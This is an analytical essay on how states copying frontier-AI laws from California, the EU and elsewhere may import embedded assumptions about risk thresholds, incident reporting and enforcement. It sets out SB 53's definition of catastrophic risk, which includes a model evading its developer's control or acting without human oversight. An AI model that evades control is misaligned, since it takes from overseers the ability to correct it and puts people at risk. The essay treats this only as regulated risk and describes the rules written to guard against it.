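# How states that adopt frontier-AI rules import the assumptions of the countries that wrote them

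## Who builds frontier AI, who writes the rules, and who copies them

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, codes and official guidance that governments apply to the most capable AI models and the companies that train them. A small number of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build these models. Most governments that want rules for them are therefore regulating foreign products, and they consult foreign rules when drafting their own, especially those of California and the European Union. Borrowing a text can save a small ministry years of work, but it may also import another country's judgments, made with its own circumstances in mind, about how much risk is acceptable and who is responsible for harm.

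### Frontier models and their makers

A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can do a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build it into many products. A frontier model is a GPAI model at or near the current limit of capability. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms this way. Because capability is hard to measure in advance, legislators often use the amount of computation that went into training as a proxy. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic, and a compute threshold is the number of operations above which legal duties begin. California's threshold for frontier models is 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10²⁵, a tenth as many.

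Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 50 of the notable models that appeared in 2025 to the United States, 30 to China, five to South Korea, and one each to Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. These figures are a rough guide, since "notable" is a broader category than "frontier". The research group Epoch AI, which keeps the underlying list, includes models for historical significance or heavy citation as well as for state-of-the-art results, and a model counts for a country if even one author works at an institution there. Far fewer developers are at the frontier. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the Californian statute covers about five to eight companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

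A frontier developer's home jurisdiction is the country or state where it is based and can be compelled directly. In practice, this means the United States, especially California, and China. A dependent state hosts no frontier developer and must govern models built elsewhere. France and Canada are borderline cases because France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both train and release general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues still classify both countries as dependent because, by outside estimates as of July 2026, neither company had trained a model above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A dependent state can still be strong in other parts of the AI industry. For example, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

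### What a state without a developer cannot do

A developer determines most of a model's abilities during training, and every product that uses the model inherits them. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the training data and later safety tuning, but the images may appear in any country where the model is available. When a bank in Nairobi buys a chatbot, a developer in San Francisco has already made most of the choices about what the model can do.

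To step in earlier, a government needs power over the developer itself. It must be able to refuse permission for a training run, send in inspectors during the run, question staff, and collect fines from assets its courts can reach. A dependent state can pass a statute claiming all of these powers, but its inspectors can't get in if the company refuses. The state can still govern the firms on its own territory that buy and deploy the model, and set conditions for selling the model there.

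A developer's home jurisdiction can reach much further. California's law, for example, covers models that a company uses internally but has not released. Large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from such use, by default every three months. California could in principle also require a licence for training, but its frontier law does not.

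### Home jurisdictions and source jurisdictions

A source jurisdiction is one whose rule another state copies. California is a source and is also home to frontier developers. The EU is a source but hosts no frontier developer, and its influence over American companies comes from the size of its market.

The EU applies its AI Act to foreign companies by making compliance a condition of selling in the EU. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act, the rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models cover any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is established, and a provider from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, so the Commission may hear of a model before training ends. Wilson Sonsini's *EU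 AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which comes to €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. Under *Article 93* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the Commission may also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

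The Commission has begun to use the milder of these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information to GPAI providers on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission's evaluation unit is small, with 36 people according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

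Market leverage also depends on how a developer distributes its model. Stanford HAI found that developers released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, a connection to the developer's servers. The developer can close that connection to customers in a given country. But once users have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, no one can effectively recall them.

A state that copies the EU's Article 93 word for word still lacks the EU market that gives companies a reason to comply. If a much smaller country made the same demand, a developer might stop selling there.

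### The main texts

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state.

The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The accompanying Code of Practice sets out detailed measures that companies may adopt to demonstrate compliance, though they may demonstrate it in other ways.

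South Korea's AI Basic Act dates from January 2025, and the Enforcement Decree that supplies its details dates from January 2026. Schwab and colleagues describe Korea as the only one of their twenty jurisdictions to have passed, on its own initiative, a binding law that links a definition to a compute threshold and then to assessment duties. Korea is a dependent state that has written a frontier law, and other governments may copy from it.

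### What a copied rule can carry

Political scientists call it policy transfer when one jurisdiction draws on another's policies or institutions to make its own, whether freely or under pressure. The narrower term legal transplant refers to moving a particular legal rule or structure from one legal system into another. A ministry engages in policy transfer when the officials it sends to Brussels return with the idea of an AI office. Parliament carries out a legal transplant if it then enacts the EU's definition of a GPAI model.

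An embedded assumption is a judgment about risk, institutions or responsibility that a rule takes for granted and that other states import when they copy its text. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk contains a simple example. The statute, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of a few listed forms, such as expert-level help in making a biological weapon.

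A billion dollars of damage is 0.025% of annual output in an economy that produces about $4 trillion a year, roughly California's output, but 10% in a country that produces $10 billion. If the smaller country copied the billion-dollar threshold, developers' safety plans would not have to address an incident that destroyed $900 million of property and hurt few people, even though it would be a national disaster there. The country could adopt this exclusion without anyone there having argued that such a loss was tolerable.

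The legislature could change the number, or it could debate the number and keep it, which would make the judgment its own. Drafters may also import a judgment that the source never made. Brookings' summary of the definition mentions more than fifty deaths but omits serious injuries, so a drafter who relied on it would unknowingly enact a narrower rule than California's.

How much this matters depends on the difference between form and force. A rule's form is the subjects and vocabulary it covers, and its force is whether it binds anyone, whom it binds, and what follows a breach. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident and sets civil penalties for violations. Singapore's framework for generative AI, as Schwab and colleagues describe it, recommends reporting incidents above a certain level of seriousness but does not specify that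 level. Both documents cover incident reporting, so they are alike in form, but only California's imposes a deadline on companies. Schwab and colleagues found the same pattern across the twenty jurisdictions they studied, where rules converged on form and diverged on force. They also caution against judging force by legal status alone, because an interviewee told them that firms in Japan take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

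### The claim in four links

The worry that states adopting foreign AI laws also import foreign assumptions that harm them is a chain of separate claims, though it is often stated as one. Different evidence bears on each claim.

1. States copy. A government takes its rule, or a recognisable part of it, from a foreign text.
2. The copy carries assumptions. Judgments about risk or institutions survive translation, negotiation and amendment.
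3. The assumptions do not fit. The copying state differs from the source in some way that matters to how the rule works.
4. The misfit causes harm. People in the copying state are worse off than they would have been under a rule the state could realistically have had instead.

The whole chain is less likely to be true than any single link. If each link has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the whole chain has only about a 40% chance.

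Copying can also be partial. Okolo and Raji (2026) report in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that the African Union's 2024 continental AI strategy shares some wording with the EU AI Act. But the EU sorts AI systems by level of risk, from unacceptable to minimal (European Commission, *AI Act* overview), while the African strategy groups risks by kind: environmental, system-level, structural, and risks to African values. If its drafters did borrow the wording, they did not adopt the EU's ranking. The strategy is non-binding guidance, which may have made it easier to depart from the EU model.

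Okolo and Raji report several critics' concern that EU-style rules suit poorer countries badly because social norms, economies and enforcement capacity differ. These differences are good reasons to expect problems, but showing that a particular clause works badly in a particular country requires more evidence.

Showing that a borrowed rule caused harm is harder still, because it requires comparing the rule with what the state would otherwise have had. A billion-dollar threshold suits a small state badly, but it has done no harm if no frontier developer would have obeyed a lower one. The realistic alternative to a borrowed law may be no law. And if a clause also works poorly in California, the clause itself is flawed, and copying has only spread the flaw.

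### Similar laws and independent agreement

Similarity between two laws does not establish even the first link. Governments that face the same companies and read the same reports of danger may arrive at the same rule separately, or they may both borrow it from an earlier source. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and Korea's decree followed in January 2026 with the same figure. Korea could have copied California, or both could have taken the figure from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The two laws also use the threshold differently. In California, the threshold alone defines a frontier model, while in Korea, as Schwab and colleagues explain, a model must also pass a state-of-the-art test and a severity test.

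The same difficulty arises inside the United States. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), another law firm's briefing, traces key elements of SB 53 to a report by a Californian expert group and also says that the bill mirrors one the New York legislature had approved. The two bills alone do not show how much of the resemblance came from borrowing and how much from shared advice.

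Better evidence of copying comes from the drafting record, such as an explanatory note that cites the foreign law or testimony from the officials who drafted the text. Many copied passages carry no acknowledgement, so the evidence has to come from the text itself. A shared feature is stronger evidence the more likely it is under copying than under independent drafting. A duty to report serious incidents is weak evidence, since almost any regulator would think of it. An odd exception in the same place in both laws is stronger, and a reference to an office that the copying state does not have is nearly conclusive. Matching round numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because people choosing a threshold from scratch also favor numbers like 50 and a billion.

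Differences between rules can also mislead. Korea's threshold is ten times the EU's, which might mean that Korean officials paid the EU little attention, but they might equally have studied its figure closely and decided that it would cover too many models.

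## Theories of why states copy foreign rules

A government's reason for copying a foreign law affects which assumptions it imports, and evidence of copying does not by itself reveal that reason. Officials who copy a law under pressure have probably read it closely and know which parts they dislike, while those who copy it because respectable governments have one may never have asked what each clause was for. Political scientists have studied these motives for decades, mostly in trade, tax and welfare policy. Comparative lawyers have instead argued over whether a rule that moves to another country is still the same rule.

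### Four mechanisms

Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) define policy diffusion as occurring when governments' decisions systematically depend on what other governments chose earlier. In their *Introduction* to a set of articles on the spread of free markets and democracy, they name four mechanisms of diffusion: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. Before attributing a policy's spread to any of these, a researcher has to rule out that each government was responding to its own circumstances.

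Coercion occurs when a powerful state, or an organisation it influences, changes a weaker state's incentives to adopt a policy. To demonstrate it, a researcher must identify who applied the pressure, show that they favoured the policy, and trace how they applied the pressure. If the International Monetary Fund (IMF) spread a policy, for example, the countries that depended most on IMF loans should have adopted it most often. In AI law, a researcher would look for a loan or trade agreement with a clause on AI rules, followed by a matching statute. The EU can apply this kind of pressure through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its 2016 privacy law, under which the Commission decides whether a foreign country's privacy law is good enough for personal data to flow there freely. The AI Act has no equivalent. A Kenyan company that sells an AI system in the EU must meet EU rules whatever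 Kenyan law says, so copying those rules into Kenyan law would not exempt the company from any of them.

Foreign pressure can also discourage states from copying rules. According to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, US politicians came to treat the EU as a hostile regulator of American firms, and a government that relies on the United States may hesitate to follow the EU. Governments sometimes welcome foreign pressure, however. Simmons and colleagues cite research suggesting that governments often accept IMF loans because they want someone else to impose the conditions.

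Under the competition theory, a government copies its rivals because it fears losing investment or exports to them. If so, small countries would watch each other more closely than the great powers. One article in the 2006 collection found that developing countries were much more likely to sign investment treaties once their main competitors had signed. The equivalent in AI law would be one country relaxing its rules to attract data centres and a rival bidder soon doing the same. Competition probably explains little about frontier safety duties, because a rule for a handful of foreign developers has little effect on where anyone builds a data centre. But investors may believe that such rules do matter, and a government that fears their reaction may set its own rules accordingly.

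Learning means that officials change their beliefs because of evidence from abroad. Suppose a ministry thinks mandatory incident reporting has a 50% chance of making AI safer, and that good results abroad are twice as likely if the rule works as if it doesn't. Good results in one country should raise the ministry's estimate to 67%, and independent good results in a second country should raise it to 80%. But if the second country has no results yet and adopted the rule only because the first had, the estimate should stay at 67%. Simmons and colleagues warn of this kind of herd behaviour, in which governments follow a few leaders and ignore what they know themselves.

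If governments were learning in this sense, adoptions would rise after a rule had visibly worked somewhere. Frontier AI laws have hardly any track record. California's duties date from January 2026, and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models from August 2026. Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, so its legislators cannot have been reacting to the results of either. They could have learned how to word a definition, or taken lessons from older fields such as privacy, but not whether a frontier law prevents accidents. Even when results arrive, governments may read them selectively. Another article in the collection found that rich countries cut public-sector jobs when the evidence suggested that cuts helped growth, but gave much less weight to evidence that larger public sectors helped it.

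In emulation, a government adopts a policy because its peers have it, because experts recommend it, or because modern states are supposed to have it, even without evidence that it works. This typically produces laws that the state lacks the means to apply. Simmons and colleagues cite a study which found that many countries ratified labour treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, but welfare spending rose afterwards only in developed countries. In *The iron cage revisited* (2000, first published in 1983), the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell argue that organisations grow alike through coercion, imitation and shared professional norms, and that imitation is most likely where goals are unclear and the technology is poorly understood. A ministry that has to regulate frontier AI faces both conditions, which is a reason to expect emulation.

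Peru may be an example of emulation. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, counts two Peruvian AI laws that echo the EU's blueprint and seventeen further bills, and reports analysts' warnings that the country lacks the means of oversight to make them work. This would also fit a government that passes laws first and hopes to hire the staff to enforce them later.

The mechanisms overlap. A ministry that studies only the two or three best-known foreign laws is learning, but from so small a sample that the result looks much like emulation. *Learning from abroad* (Dolowitz and Marsh, 2000) distinguishes three ways policy transfer can fail. The borrower may know too little about how the policy worked, leave out the parts that made it work, or overlook differences between the two countries. A state that copied SB 53's reporting duty without its penalties would make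 the second mistake, and one that copied the billion-dollar threshold without considering the size of its own economy would make the third.

Lodge and James (2003), in *The limitations of 'policy transfer' and 'lesson drawing' for public policy research*, doubt that anyone can separate policy transfer from ordinary policy-making. Their doubt is reasonable for AI law, since almost every drafter has read the EU AI Act. It is a good reason to identify how each rule reached the state that adopted it, rather than treat "transfer" as an explanation.

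### The Brussels effect and frontier models

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to regulate world markets without other governments' agreement. Commentators now use it for almost any European influence. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates four things that go by the name:

- The EU applies its own law to foreign companies whose actions have effects in the EU. The Commission's requests for information from model providers in August 2026 were of this kind.
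- A foreign legislature writes a law that follows the EU's to a significant extent. Greenleaf's example is Chile.
- A company chooses to follow EU rules in its operations worldwide. This is Bradford's main meaning, and Greenleaf's example is Anthropic.
- The EU gets its standards into a treaty or an international technical standard, which other countries then implement.

If a developer follows EU rules everywhere, people in a dependent state such as Kenya may get a safer model without any Kenyan law, but they will lose it if the developer stops doing so. A parliament that copies the EU AI Act gives its country a law of its own, but also imports whatever assumptions the Act makes.

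The treaty route is the least visible. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) describes how the EU approached negotiations over an AI convention at the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU. In November 2022 the EU's governments authorised the Commission to negotiate for consistency with the AI Act, and the draft instructions called for full compatibility. To the extent that the Commission succeeded, a country that joins the convention may adopt some of the AI Act's choices without its officials having read the Act.

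*Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) sets out five conditions that Bradford's central claim, which is about companies, depends on. The EU market must be large enough that companies want to be in it. The EU must have the regulatory capacity to write and enforce its rules. The rules must be strict enough that a company complying with them will usually comply with everyone else's too. Their target must be inelastic, meaning that companies cannot easily escape the rules and customers will keep buying despite them. The product must be non-divisible, meaning that making one version for the EU and another for everyone else is impossible or too expensive.

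The market-size condition holds for frontier AI. The EU has about 450 million consumers, and few large developers would readily give up access to them. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) reports that Meta earns roughly a quarter of its global revenue in Europe.

The EU's regulatory capacity is more doubtful. Almada and Radu judged that the EU had it, because it had hired AI experts and had decades of experience with product safety. But that experience comes from products such as machinery and medical devices, and testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon takes different skills. The Commission's evaluation unit is also small.

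Almada and Radu found in February 2024 that the EU's rules for models with systemic risk were stricter than those of other jurisdictions. California has since passed a law that is stricter in some respects. The EU's rules cover more models because their compute threshold is lower, but a developer that satisfies the Commission must still meet California's reporting duties on internal use.

The systemic-risk rules are hard to escape, because moving offices out of the EU does not exempt a developer that still sells there. Almada and Radu add that companies have some say over whether the Act's other heavy duties apply to them. A provider of a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, can avoid those duties by declaring, within the Act's criteria, that its particular system is not high-risk. Developers have less say over the systemic-risk label, which follows from a compute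 threshold or a Commission decision. They can still keep a model out of the EU, and this option becomes more attractive the more the rules raise the model's price or reduce its usefulness.

Scholars disagree most about non-divisibility. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that companies can easily vary AI products by country, since users can switch models and other firms tailor the products to particular uses. Almada and Radu reply, in effect, that few companies can afford to train a general-purpose model, and that maintaining a separate EU version may cost more than following EU rules everywhere.

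Both are partly right, because some changes to a frontier model are harder to limit to one country than others. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) uses the term "early forking" for a change so early in development that a company would have to maintain two sets of technology from then on. If a rule led a developer to remove certain virology papers from its training data, a version that included them would need another training run, which is expensive. By contrast, a developer can in principle switch off a filter on the finished model's answers for one country. Documents are even easier to separate by country, since an incident report sent to the Commission does not reach a ministry in Nairobi unless someone sends it there.

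The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for rules that change how a model is trained and weakest for rules that require reports, documents and access for inspectors. Frontier laws consist largely of these reporting and access duties. A state that relies on the EU may benefit from a safer model, but it will not learn what the EU learns about that model, and it will have no power to act on a problem that affects only its own people.

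Bradford's theory also explains why governments pass laws modelled on EU rules. Companies that already follow those rules may lobby other governments to adopt them, so that their competitors bear the same costs. They may also oppose laws that conflict with EU rules. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* gives the example of LinkedIn, which would strongly resist a second, incompatible set of rules because its algorithms draw on a single worldwide network of users. A dependent state has no local frontier developer to do this lobbying. Foreign companies may do it, but they may equally prefer that the country have no law.

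### Whether the rule survives the move

Comparative lawyers have disagreed since the 1970s about what happens when a copied rule enters a different legal system. Alan Watson argued in *Legal Transplants* (1974) that rules move easily between systems. He held that most legal change in the West came from borrowing, above all from Roman law, and that lawyers borrowed successfully even when they knew little about the society a rule came from. German courts were still applying Roman rules on contracts in the nineteenth century.

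In *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'* (1997), Pierre Legrand argued that a rule cannot move from one country to another, because it consists of both words and the meaning that local lawyers give them. The new country gets only "a meaningless form of words", to which its own lawyers attach a different meaning. For example, one of Schwab and colleagues' interviewees said that firms in Japan take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". If so, another country could translate the guidance perfectly and still find that its own firms ignore it.

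Otto Kahn-Freund took a position between these in *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (1974). He suggested that some rules are like a carburettor, which works in any car it fits, and others are like a kidney, which a new body may reject. He thought rules closely tied to a country's distribution of political power were the most likely to fail. One of his examples was Britain's Industrial Relations Act of 1971, which borrowed from American labour law. British unions had a different relationship with employers and the courts, and most refused to register under the Act. Parliament repealed most of it in 1974.

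Watson's account, in which rules move easily between legal systems, fits compute thresholds well. 10^26 operations is the same quantity in California and South Korea, and a judge needs no particular legal tradition to compare two numbers, although lawyers may argue about which operations to count. But applying the threshold requires knowing how much computation went into the model. California can penalise a developer on its own territory for a false statement, whereas a dependent state has to trust the developer's figure or rely on outside estimates. The number also comes without the reasoning behind it, so officials may keep it for years without knowing what it was meant to indicate.

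A duty to report to a regulator is harder to transplant. It works only if an office can read the reports and act on them, the company trusts that office with confidential information, and the company has something to lose by not reporting. Under SB 53, companies report to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the state can fine them. A country that copied the clause would have to choose its own office, perhaps a telecoms regulator with no AI staff, and the companies might have no assets there from which to collect a fine. Kahn-Freund's account fits here because the duty depends on who has power over whom.

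Legrand's objection applies best to the vague words in such a duty. Lawyers in two countries may read the same sentence and disagree about whether an incident is "serious". His argument overstates the problem for thresholds, however, and the copying state can reduce disagreement even over vague words by adding examples or issuing guidance.

Thresholds and reporting rules are usually copied together, since the threshold determines which developers have to report. This makes a copied law look more complete than it is, because the threshold transfers easily but the rules that are supposed to make developers report transfer poorly.

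### Predictions about the AI Act

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT, and based it on the Commission's original proposal. They tentatively concluded that companies would extend parts of the Act beyond the EU and that other governments would copy parts of it. They thought governments might do so because they expected the EU's rules to be good, encountered them in international negotiations, wanted to spare companies a second set of duties, or responded to incentives such as trade rules. They considered a Brussels effect more likely than a "Washington effect" or a "Beijing effect".

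They noted that legislators might add rules for general-purpose models, which the proposal lacked, and the final Act contains them. Legislatures elsewhere have been slower to copy the Act. CEPA found few imitators beyond Peru. When it wrote, similar bills in Canada and Brazil were stuck in their legislatures, and the UK, Japan, Singapore and others were choosing lighter rules. Almada reports that American lawyers see the EU's influence in Colorado's AI law, but also that Korea's law and Japan's bill avoided some of the Act's stricter requirements.

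It is too early to call the forecast wrong. Simmons and colleagues show that privatisation, financial openness and democracy each spread along an S-shaped curve, with a few hesitant adopters at first and a rapid rise later. A count taken soon after the Act passed could fall at the bottom of such a curve, or it could already include most of the copying that will ever happen. Almada gives reasons to expect less copying of the Act than of the GDPR. Many countries lack the expertise to apply the Act, and some legislators will deliberately avoid following the EU to develop their own approach or follow another ally.

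Almada and Radu agreed that the AI Act would have a limited Brussels effect, but argued that its spread could weaken the rights the EU wants to promote. This is because the EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power, and they have not given it a general power to protect fundamental rights. The Commission therefore relied mainly on the EU's power to harmonise the internal market and wrote the Act as a product-safety law.

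Product-safety law treats risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its severity, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring a thousand people counts the same as one certain injury. This formula works well for a faulty lift but badly for discrimination, because a hiring program that slightly disadvantages one ethnic group may do little harm in any single decision but a great deal over ten years. The method also leaves companies and private standards bodies to decide what a right requires in technical terms.

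Most national parliaments are under no such constitutional limit. A parliament that copied the AI Act's structure would adopt a solution to a problem it does not have. This is one of the clearest examples of an embedded assumption in AI law. Almada and Radu think such copying is less likely than companies spreading the same weakness through their products, but they expect some governments short of technical expertise to rely on the EU to handle the complexity. But copying need not preserve the weakness. According to Almada, Brazil's bill takes its framework from the AI Act and tries to strengthen the protection of rights.

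The argument is also weaker for frontier models than for hiring software. The catastrophic risks in SB 53 are deaths, injuries and property damage, the harms product-safety law was designed for. A country that copied only the rules on severe accidents would lose less than one that relied on the same method to prevent discrimination.

Crum expects states to copy foreign AI rules selectively, rather than adopt them wholesale or converge on a single standard. He draws on Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance, in which several governments face the same problem, none knows the best solution, and none is in charge. They watch one another's results and copy selectively, taking account of how far their circumstances differ. Crum argues that the AI Act suits this process because it is mostly procedural and leaves many of its standards for later. It also combines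 two strategies, with national authorities supervising most high-risk systems and the Commission supervising general-purpose models. He considers the Act a poor template because it leaves options open.

Procedural law may be hard to copy well, but a parliament can still quickly enact a duty to "assess and mitigate systemic risks". The difficulty begins when someone has to decide what counts as an adequate assessment. Crum's claim that the AI market will be fragmented also applies more to applications than to frontier models, which only a few companies make. Mutual learning requires officials with time to follow several foreign laws and judge their results. Japan has such officials, but a ministry with three people working on AI may copy one text and never return to it.

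### Compliance and consent

Mei and Broyde criticise admirers of the Brussels effect for treating its success as a sign that EU rules deserve to spread. Meta and Google changed their practices because the EU could fine them or shut them out of its market, so their compliance does not show that anyone agrees with the rules. Drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, they argue that legitimate authority requires people to believe in the lawmaker's right to command them, and Brazilians and Kenyans never gave the EU that right. Mei and Broyde also place the spread of EU rules in a longer history, in which European jurists refused to recognise other peoples' sovereignty until those peoples adopted European institutions.

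Their objection is sound for companies. If Meta follows a European privacy rule in Brazil, this shows nothing about what Brazilians want, since Meta does not represent them. But Mei and Broyde extend the argument to governments, where it is weaker. When Brazil's Congress passes a law, the law's authority comes from Brazil's constitution and voters, even if every sentence was first written in Brussels. Congress can also amend or repeal it. Watson's history suggests that such borrowing is normal. It is often a free choice, and it saves work, since a small ministry that copies a competent law can spend its time on enforcement instead of drafting.

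Joseph Raz, one of the philosophers Mei and Broyde cite, supports this reply. He held that an authority is legitimate if it helps people do what they already have reason to do. If a borrowed reporting rule protects Kenyans better than anything their government could have written in the time available, the government has a reason to use it under Raz's test.

The reply fails in two situations. A government may have copied because it feared losing trade or aid, in which case the choice was hardly free. Establishing whether this happened requires the kind of evidence Simmons and colleagues demand. Or the legislature may have voted without knowing what it was adopting. The ease of borrowing adds to this risk, because much of the work avoided is the debate in which legislators would have noticed that a billion dollars is a larger share of a small economy.

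### What each theory predicts

Applied to frontier AI law, the theories lead to different expectations.

| Theory | Who copies | What they copy | How well it works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coercion | States that depend on the source for loans, trade or security | Whatever the stronger state demands | Only while the pressure lasts |
| Competition | States bidding for the same investment | Their rivals' rules, often lighter ones | May attract investment; any safety benefit is incidental |
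| Learning | States that have seen results abroad | Rules with a record of success | Well, if the evidence is good and conditions are similar |
| Emulation | States with the same peers and expert advisers | Visible features, such as an AI office or risk categories | Badly where staff and money are lacking |
| Brussels effect | Companies, then the legislatures they lobby | EU rules that are costly to follow in only one market | Better for changes in training than for reports and inspections |
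| Watson | Any state whose lawyers know the foreign text | Almost any rule | Often well |
| Legrand | Any state | Words without their original meaning | Unpredictably |
| Kahn-Freund | Any state | Technical rules and rules tied to political power | Well for a compute threshold, badly for a reporting duty |
| Almada and Radu | Companies, and states short of technical expertise | The AI Act's product-safety method | Better for accidents than for rights |
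| Crum | Regulators that follow one another's results | Selected provisions, with changes | Better over time, if officials can keep watching |

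## What the source laws assume about risk and accountability

Many of the assumptions in frontier-AI laws are found in definitions, exceptions and lists of who must comply, which a hurried drafter may copy without examining. The laws of California, the EU and China differ most over who decides that a model is safe enough.

### California's reliance on the developer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Every developer above the threshold must report critical safety incidents, publish a short report with each release, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Such a developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Large developers must also publish a plan, called a frontier AI framework,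 and summaries of their risk assessments.

The clause on civil penalties covers only large developers. A young company that trained a frontier model with investors' money would have to report an incident, but it would face no penalty under this clause for failing to do so. The Legislature wanted to spare smaller companies, though it acknowledged in its findings that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks too and require another law. A drafter abroad who copies the operative clauses without reading the findings will miss that warning.

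Besides passing the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
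- evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out harms that build up slowly, such as discrimination in hiring, and is unclear about some fast ones. If a model ran a million small frauds that together took $2 billion, lawyers could argue over whether they counted as a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

The definition also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". An American state has little power over federal agencies, so the exception makes sense in California. Kenya has no federal government. If a Kenyan drafter kept the phrase, the exception would either be meaningless or apply to the United States. Changing it to "the national government" would exempt Kenya's own army and police for a reason that comes from American federalism.

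The statute leaves the main judgment about risk to the companies. Each large developer must describe in a framework how it sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reduces the risk once a model passes them. The statute doesn't set a maximum risk or forbid the release of a dangerous model. The developer must follow its own framework, so the fewer commitments it makes there, the fewer it can break. It may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

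There is a reasonable case for this approach. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. California's officials know less about frontier models than the developers do, and a limit they wrote in 2025 might have been wrong by 2026. But the approach depends on people who can read a framework, see that it is weak and embarrass the company. California has many such people, including the developers' own staff. The statute protects staff who report a violation or a serious danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority.

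Developers must report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A loss of control that injures even one person is reportable, although it falls below the 50-casualty threshold. Theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer need not report a theft if the thieves have copied the model but not yet used it.

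The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, this is 0.01% of revenue. A fine that small is unlikely to deter anyone by itself, so the law must rely largely on publicity and on companies' wish to stay on good terms with their home state.

### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a frontier-AI bill, in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. That version set the casualty threshold at 100 people and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

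The governor and legislature then agreed to replace most of it with California's text. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the original article and adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. Its findings also match California's. They apply California's claim to be "leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation" to New York, and they repeat a reference to "wildfire forecasting and prevention", although wildfires are a more pressing problem in California than in New York. The act drops the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and lets developers set their own thresholds, as California does. The governor signed this version on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

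New York did adapt the enforcement provisions. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred. They report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already receives cybersecurity reports from banks on the same timetable. Large developers fund the office, each paying a share of its costs. The office can write further rules, including new reporting requirements. Penalties are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

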